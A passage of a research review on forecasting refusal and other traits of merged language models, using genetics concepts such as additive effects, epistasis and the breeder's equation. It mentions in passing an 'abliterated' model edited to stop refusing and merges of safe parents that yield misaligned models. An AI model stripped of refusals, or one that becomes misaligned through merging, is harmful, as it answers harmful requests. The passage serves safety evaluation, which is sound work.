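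Hitit and colleagues also report that these merges usually beat the best single checkpoint. That claim is less certain, because 9 of the 12 Qwen3-4B checkpoints scored higher than the figure they give for the best checkpoint.

The distance between the merged model and its base predicted harm better than the sophistication of the merging method. TIES and adding task vectors generally kept this distance below 50. TSV and Iso-C moved the models much further, often by 100 to 300 in the smaller models and over 300 in the larger ones, and accuracy fell. A developer can calculate this distance before running the merged model. However, the comparison covers only a few merging rules, which also differ in other ways. Shrinking an Iso-C update to the length of an ordinary one would show whether distance is the cause.

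TIES could have had little effect either way, because the researchers kept only the largest 10% of each task vector's entries and multiplied the result by 0.1. Its small gains therefore don't show whether resolving sign conflicts is useful. The researchers also found that merges of specialists in mathematics and medicine lost very little, so clearly separate roles seem to make a merge safer to predict.

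The study missed a chance to test how merging affects refusal. Its 12 fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B include one trained for safety and one "abliterated" model, which had been edited to stop it refusing. One merge of all 12 beat the base model, but none of the 16 benchmarks shows which parent's refusal behaviour prevailed.

### Relatives and family trees

Hu and colleagues calculate model kinship from the similarity between two parents' task vectors. After repeated merges of closely related models stopped producing gains, adding merges with a less related model produced further gains.

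This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that pairs with similar task vectors merged better under all five rules after accounting for the other measurements, but the two studies measure different outcomes. Two identical parents keep all their skills when merged but gain nothing from each other, so high kinship can be good for retention and bad for improvement. Someone who wants to preserve refusals needs a forecast of retention.

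Later work relies less on a single kinship score. *SimMerge* feeds several similarity measurements to a predictor that chooses the merging rule and the order of merges. Hitit and colleagues didn't see gains stagnate in the same way, but they merged separate fine-tunes in one step instead of repeatedly merging already merged models.

A model's ancestry is easier to find than task vectors, when developers record it. Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models on Hugging Face and found that models from the same family had more similar metadata and documentation than unrelated models did. Two fine-tunes of one model also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled that model, because descendants often changed in the same direction.

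The traits in that study were features such as licences and supported languages. Two models that share an ancestor can probably be merged, but shared ancestry is a poor guide to how they respond to harmful requests, since the safety-trained and abliterated Llama models also share an ancestor.

### Which predictors have faced a safety test

The table lists each predictor with its main test and says whether that test measured a safety trait.

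| Predictor | Main test | Result | Safety trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 190 pairs of image classifiers | Correlation at most 0.08 | No |
| Size of the update | 639 single-fact adapters | Correlation 0.10 | Only the one confounded test on refusal |
| Distance between gradients | 190 pairs of image classifiers | Correlation −0.06 to −0.26 | No |
| Base model's knowledge | 639 single-fact and 81 task adapters | Consistent trend | No |
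| Fitted sum of 28 measurements | 190 pairs, one task held out | Correlation 0.45 to 0.70 | No |
| Kinds of task | Eight comparisons by Zhu and colleagues | All eight correct | Safety updates, but no refusal rates |
| Prompt-trait vectors | Distilled preferences | Correlation 0.35 to 0.81 | No |
| Whether the partner shares the trait | Misaligned adapters in two models | Large difference | Yes, misalignment |

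The only clear success in forecasting a safety trait came from the simplest method, which requires testing the partner model's behaviour. None of the geometric measurements can yet replace this test. Zhu and colleagues cite the PermDoRA study as evidence that simple angles between updates are not a stable predictor.

### A forecast from single updates

The evidence supports a more direct method, which is to measure what each update does to refusals by itself, at the strength it will have in the merge, and then add the effects. For parents A and B with mixing weights α and β, the forecast for one prompt is

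log-odds(merged) = log-odds(base + α × τ_A) + log-odds(base + β × τ_B) − log-odds(base)

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the merging rule, the mixing weights and a set of prompts. Include harmful and harmless requests, both as raw text and in every template that users might send, as well as questions that resemble each parent's training data.
2. Measure the probability that the base model and each parent refuse each prompt, and convert it to log-odds. The parents' scores show whether they have the trait at all.
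3. Add each update alone to the base model at its planned mixing weight, and score the resulting models on the same prompts.
4. Add the effects for each prompt, convert the result back to a probability, and average over the prompts.
5. Build a few of the planned merges and compare their scores with the forecasts.

Step 3 matters because applying half of an update can produce much more or much less than half of its effect. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merges lacked this control, and predictions made by averaging the parents' overall log-odds differed from the merges' actual refusal rates by 61 and 45 percentage points.

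The procedure saves work when there are many possible merges. Forecasting all 45 even merges of ten parents requires scoring 21 models (the base model, the ten parents and ten half-strength updates), plus the test merges.

Forecasting from the parents suits linear averaging and SLERP merges of light fine-tunes best. TIES compares the parents to decide which entries to keep, so a parent's update on its own differs from the form it takes in the merge. A developer also shouldn't choose the merging rule that departs least from the forecast, because *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* found that such departures can't rank merging rules.

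Suppose a developer plans an even merge of a safety model, A, and a programming model, B. The test set has equal numbers of direct and disguised harmful requests, plus some harmless ones. For simplicity, all prompts of one kind have the same log-odds of refusal. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Direct harmful | Disguised harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Parent A | +6 | +2 | −1 |
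| Parent B | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Base plus half of A's update | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Base plus half of B's update | −0.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Forecast for the merge | +3.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Forecast refusal rate | 97% | 62% | 3% |

For disguised requests, the forecast is 1 + (−3.5) − (−3) = +0.5. Over both kinds of harmful request, the merged model should refuse 80%. Averaging the parents' refusal rates would give 50%, and averaging their log-odds for each prompt would give 57%. Both are lower than the forecast because half of A's update produces most of the full update's effect on disguised requests. It raises their log-odds of refusal by 4, compared with 5 for the full update.

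The developer then builds the merge and measures log-odds of refusal of +3.3 for direct requests, −1.0 for disguised requests and −3.6 for harmless ones. The forecasts for direct and harmless requests were nearly right, but the merged model refuses only 27% of disguised requests, an interaction of −1.5. The programming update has weakened the safety update where it was least secure. A single combined refusal rate would have been 62% instead of the forecast 80%, and the developer could not have seen from it that almost all of the error came from disguised requests.

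One test merge can also improve the forecast for other proportions. If the second-order expansion holds, the interaction is proportional to the product of the mixing weights. An interaction of −1.5 at weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then implies −1.5 × (0.7 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.5) = −1.26 at 0.7 and 0.3. The developer would add this to a new forecast based on applying each update alone at its new weight, then build one more merge to check the combined forecast.

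There seems to be no published test of the whole procedure on refusals. It would also miss several kinds of failure.

The forecast covers only the prompts in the test set. If a parent comes without training records, the set may lack the cue that brings out its misalignment.

Two updates that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. Adding up the effects measured on each parent would wrongly predict a safe model, so a developer who downloads parents from strangers should test every merge before releasing it.

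Testing pairs may not be enough for larger merges. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Zheng and Allen-Blanchette studied 24 small image networks and found that over 90% of the triples whose pairs all merged well did not merge well as a group. They had aligned the networks' hidden units before merging, so the figure may be much lower for fine-tunes of one language model. But the interactions that Zhu and colleagues measured also grew quickly as they added tasks, so a forecast for a merge of six models needs at least one test with all six.

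A developer who measures refusal from the first words of an answer will miss a model that begins with a refusal and then complies, or one that agrees to a long programming task and reaches the harmful part later. The developer can also mistake damage for a change in safety, because a merged model that produces nonsense neither refuses nor helps. The developer therefore also has to read or score complete answers from the test merges.

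## Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

The forecasting procedure above uses definitions from genetics, such as additive effects and epistasis, but not the laws of inheritance. Those laws follow from how organisms reproduce, and merging works differently.

### Blending inheritance

Before biologists knew about genes, many assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin pointed out in 1867 that the descendants of one exceptional individual would then become more like the rest of the population with each generation. As Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2017) recount in *The infinitesimal model*, Darwin saw this loss of variation as a serious problem, because natural selection needs variation to act on.

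The size of the loss is easy to calculate. If X and Y are the trait scores of two unrelated parents from a population with variance V, and their offspring is exactly intermediate, then the variance among offspring is

Var((X + Y)/2) = V/4 + V/4 = V/2

Each generation of averaging halves the variance, and after ten generations about a thousandth is left.

Mendelian genetics solved Darwin's problem, because parents pass on intact genes instead of a blend. The infinitesimal model, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's 1918 paper, assumes a very large number of genes with tiny effects. Under this model, the scores of offspring in one family follow a bell curve around their parents' mean, with a variance V₀ that doesn't depend on the parents' scores. If the population's variance is V, the next generation's is V/2 + V₀, so the variance settles at 2V₀, half of it between families and half within them.

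The extra V₀ comes from segregation, in which each parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene at random. Two Aa plants may be equally tall, but their offspring can be aa, Aa or AA. The table compares the two kinds of inheritance for V₀ = 50.

| Generation | Averaging, starting at 100 | Segregation, starting at 100 | Segregation, starting at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
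| 2 | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.9 |

If the trait is additive, even merging random pairs gives the results in the averaging column. After a few rounds, all the models refuse about equally often, so a developer who wants a safer one has little to choose from. This may partly explain why repeated merging stagnated for Hu and colleagues. The parents of their best merges had a kinship of 0.05 in the first round and 0.93 in the second.

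Averaging more models at once also reduces variance. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained nine specialists from each of several base models and built 10,866 merges from subsets of them. The variance in loss (prediction error) among merges of k specialists fell roughly as 1/k, as it would for an average of k independent updates.

The small pool must have contributed to this. For an additive score, drawing four of nine specialists without replacement leaves 16% of the original variance, compared with 25% for an unlimited pool. Drawing all nine leaves none, because there is only one possible subset.

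The variance shrinks because of averaging, but developers can use other mixing weights. For an additive trait, mixing weights α and β multiply the variance of the updates' effects by α² + β². This factor is 0.5 for an even average and 2 when a developer adds both updates in full. Adding both in full also changes the model's weights more, which makes curvature and interactions matter more.

Developers can also restore variation by fine-tuning each merged model before the next round. If this adds independent variation with variance F, the population's variance settles at 2F, just as it settles at 2V₀ with segregation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a six-generation population of merged adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which each generation continues training from the parent adapter on 300 new and 150 old examples. Unlike segregation, which is random, fine-tuning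 depends on the training data developers choose.

### No spread among siblings

*The infinitesimal model with dominance* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2022) divides an offspring's genetic value into a part that all its siblings share and a random residual. For an additive trait, the shared part is the average of the two parents' values. A merged model has only the shared part, because merging the same parents with the same mixing weights and deterministic rule always produces the same model.

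Breeders depend on the residual variation among siblings. With V₀ = 50 cm², siblings' heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, and the tallest of 20 would on average be 13 cm above the midparent value. A developer who merges the same two models 20 times gets 20 copies of one model. The copies' test scores may differ if answers are sampled at random, but picking the one with the best score gains nothing.

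DARE can produce siblings, or different merged models from the same parents, because it drops weight changes at random. But it rescales the changes it keeps, which should make the siblings behave similarly in a large network unless the drop rate is extreme.

Taking each layer intact from a randomly chosen parent would be closer to genetic segregation than averaging weights is. Two 32-layer parents could have about 4.3 billion such offspring, but many might refuse very little, as Zong and colleagues' half-aligned hybrids did.

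A deterministic merge of the same parents always produces the same model, which makes merges easier to forecast than offspring. In the infinitesimal model at equilibrium, even perfect knowledge of both parents' genetic values explains only half of the genetic variance among offspring, and the other half is due to chance. Forecasts of a deterministic merge have no such limit, so any error comes from the forecasting method or the measurements.

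### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with

R = h²S

*Fisher's infinitesimal model* (Turelli, 2017) defines S as the selected parents' mean minus their population's mean. R is the mean of their offspring minus the mean offspring would have had without selection. Heritability, h², is the additive variance V_A divided by the total variance V_P. The equation assumes that parents and offspring experience the same range of environments and resemble each other only because they share gene variants that don't interact.

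In the earlier plant example, S was 10 cm and R was 4 cm. The offspring did not inherit the other 6 cm because the chosen plants were tall partly for reasons they could not pass on, such as good soil.

Suppose that 20 fine-tuned models have an average refusal log-odds of 1, and that a developer selects several with an average of 3, so S = 2. If merging is additive and the scores are exact, merges of the selected models also average 3. Merges of randomly chosen models average 1, so R = 2 and h² = 1. The merged models keep the full advantage because merging uses the same weights that produced the parents' behaviour.

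If a quarter of the variance in measured scores is test error, the selected models' true average is probably only 2.5, and R = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The 0.75 is h², which here is the reliability of the refusal test. If merging isn't additive, R/S could be below or above 1, and the developer would have to estimate that ratio from many merges.

The table shows which quantities in the equation have a counterpart.

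| Quantity | In breeding | In merging |
|---|---|---|
| S | Advantage of the selected parents | Easy to calculate once the developer has defined a population |
| R | Advantage of their offspring over offspring of unselected parents | Measurable, but requires merges of randomly chosen models |
| V_A | Variance due to the average effects of gene variants | None without a population of merges |
| Environmental variance | Soil, weather and care | None once training ends, apart from test error |

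The main difficulty is defining the population. If a handful of checkpoints have a true variance of 1 in refusal log-odds and the test adds an error variance of 1, the ratio of true to total variance is 0.5. Including a model edited to stop it refusing might raise the true variance to 9 and the ratio to 0.9, although the other models have not changed. Heritability also differs between fields of wheat, but a breeder's field is a real population whose members will reproduce, whereas a few checkpoints that a developer picked for their benchmark scores are not a sample of any particular population.

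### A weight is not a gene

A single weight means little by itself, as the two-unit network from the first section shows. Both copies compute the first input minus the second, but hidden unit 1 has an output weight of +1 in one copy and −1 in the other because the units are swapped.

If we add 1 to unit 1's output weight in each copy, the first copy computes twice the first input minus the second input. In the second copy, the weight goes from −1 to 0, so the network returns just the first input. The same change at the same position has different effects on two networks that behaved identically, so no "refusal weight" has the same role in different base models.

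However, a gene's effect also depends on its context. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that geneticists often measure this effect relative to a reference genotype, which can be an arbitrary choice such as one of the parental strains. A base model is a natural reference for its own fine-tunes, and their shared pretraining keeps their hidden units in the same order. The best counterpart of a gene variant is then a whole task vector, not a single weight. Unlike a gene variant, which is present in zero, one or two copies, a task vector can be scaled to any strength.

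Model merging allows combinations that breeding doesn't. Hitit and colleagues merged 12 checkpoints at once, whereas a plant can't have 12 parents that contribute equally. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a model trained on toxic comments, but a breeder can't subtract a parent. With mixing weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the merged model lies outside the range between its parents, and the variance of an additive trait rises 2.5-fold instead of halving, as it would with equal weights.

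Developers also choose mixing weights after seeing how the merges perform. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* tested splits of 50:50, 30:70 and 70:30 for each merge and chose the best on 20 validation questions per dataset. It reported scores on 60 other questions, so the choice doesn't inflate the results. But the surviving merges still reflect selection as well as inheritance, so an experiment on inheritance should fix the mixing weights in advance.

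None of this affects the formulas for additive effects and interactions, which work for any number of updates at any strength, including negative ones.

### Functional and statistical epistasis

Geneticists use "epistasis" in two ways, and a result about one may not hold for the other. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025) distinguishes *functional epistasis*, the mechanistic interaction between genes inside an organism, from *statistical epistasis*, the departure from an additive model in a population. Statistical epistasis depends on how common the gene variants are.

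The plants in the first section illustrate an interaction measured on individuals. The two replacements added 20 cm and 10 cm separately but 50 cm together. *Survival of the Curviest* gives a formula for the additive share of such a difference. Here that share is (20 + 10)/50 = 60%, whether the tall plants are rare or common.

*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) shows how different the statistical measure can be. In one of its models, with effects given here in centimetres, each copy of variant B makes a cc plant 10 cm shorter and a CC plant 10 cm taller, but has no effect on a Cc plant.

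If C is rare, nearly every plant is cc, so B almost always lowers height and an additive model fits well. If C and c are equally common, B raises height as often as it lowers it and its average effect is zero, even though the genes work the same way in both cases. The table gives the additive share of the genetic variance when B and C are equally common.

| Frequency of B and of C | Additive share of variance |
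|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 0% |

In natural populations, most variants are probably either rare or nearly universal. If variant frequencies follow a standard distribution of this kind in a population of 1,000, the expected additive share in the same model is 92%.

Twin data are consistent with this. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between non-identical twins. Non-identical twins share half of the additive variance, so additive inheritance predicts this two-to-one ratio. Interactions would raise the ratio and a shared home would lower it, so the two effects could cancel, but Hill and colleagues consider an exact cancellation unlikely.

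The main criticism is that a large additive variance is not evidence that genes act additively. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, point out that the usual calculation first fits the best additive model and counts only the remainder as interaction. When they fitted dominance or interaction first, each explained a large share of the variance in simulated traits, even when the simulated genes acted purely additively. For human height, both alternatives gave higher estimates than the additive model.

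Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) go further in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, arguing that most of the genetic variance that persists under selection is non-additive. Hill and colleagues accept that genes interact but argue that these interactions usually contribute little to the variance in a population. Huang and Mackay agree that additive variance is usually large.

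That claim does not show that an additive forecast will be accurate for a single merge. Suppose a base model's refusal log-odds are 0, update A or update B alone raises them to 1, and both together lower them to −1. An additive forecast for the merged model is +2, a refusal rate of 88%, but the model refuses only 27% of requests.

In a population of 10,000 models where updates A and B each occur independently in 1% of models, only about one model would have both. Additive effects would account for 95% of the variance, so the interaction would hardly be noticeable. If each update occurred in half of the models, the additive share would be 18%. A developer who merges A and B builds the rare model that has both.

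Sackton and Hartl (2016) similarly warn in *Genotypic Context and Epistasis in Individuals and Populations* that predictions for individuals from population studies are likely to underestimate the effects of genetic context. For merging, the functional definition of epistasis is the useful one, and the four-model subtraction measures functional epistasis directly.

### A crossed population of merges

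Variance components could still help developers who make many merges, if they first build a suitable population. Breeders do this with crossed designs, in which each parent reproduces with many partners. A parent's effect then shows up across all its offspring, and the offspring of an unusual pair differ noticeably from both parents' averages.

A version for refusal could combine ten safety fine-tunes with ten skill fine-tunes of the same base model, making 100 even merges. The researchers would draw the parents at random from a defined pool, such as all public fine-tunes of that base, and fix the merging rule in advance. They would then describe the refusal log-odds of the merge of safety parent i and skill parent j as

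score = overall mean + effect of i + effect of j + interaction of i and j + test error

This invented example has three parents of each kind. The cells show refusal log-odds.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The forecast for the first cell is its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean, or 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. The actual score is 4.5, so the interaction is 0.5. Over the whole table, the safety parents account for 46% of the variation, the skill parents for another 46% and the interactions for 8%.

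If each merge had only one score, the researchers couldn't separate test error from interactions. Merges have no siblings to use as replicates, so the researchers would test each merge on several separate sets of prompts. They would also repeat the analysis for each prompt format, because the interactions depend on the format. Retraining some parents with new random seeds would show how much of a parent's effect comes from its training data and how much from chance.

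If interactions were small, developers could score part of the grid and predict the rest from the row and column means. The result would apply only to that pool of parents and that merging rule. One pair could still be dangerous even if interactions were small on average.

Several experiments come close to this design. Wang and colleagues merged every possible subset of their nine specialists for the smaller base models, including all 36 pairs. But they measured loss, and they analysed its average and spread for each number of specialists rather than each specialist's contribution. A curve fitted to merges of one, two and four specialists closely predicted the average loss for merges of up to nine, though individual subsets varied considerably around that average. Benchmark scores were noisier than loss and levelled off earlier.

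Jeong and colleagues scored all 28 pairs of eight specialists, but only one of the eight was trained for safety, so their data can't show how much safety-trained parents differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues' 190 pairs of image classifiers form a complete cross of 20 parents, but they don't include a safety trait. Rahamim and colleagues concluded that the mergeability of language-model adapters depends more on the adapter than on its partners. A variance analysis of Zhou and colleagues' cross could test whether this also holds for image classifiers. If it does, parent effects should be much larger than interactions.

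Outside language models, *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes crossing four mothers with four fathers among simulated agents, in all 16 combinations, with 40 offspring from each. The parents accounted for roughly 36% to 53% of the variance in five traits, including speed and exploration. Interactions were substantial for several traits, and the paper warns against treating the system as simply additive.

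Real organisms can also depart a good deal from additivity in such designs. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* examined ten traits in a yeast cross with many parents. After 72 hours, genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these traits, but purely additive effects explained only 38% to 76%.

Public models already form large family trees, and analysing them would take fewer resources than making a new cross. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses ancestry to predict model performance, includes 143 members of the Qwen2.5-7B family, some of them merges. Animal breeders routinely estimate variance components from irregular pedigrees, but developers of public merges have usually chosen the parents and mixing weights for performance, and many records are incomplete. It would therefore be hard to separate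 the effects of inheritance on a merged model from those of its developer's selection.
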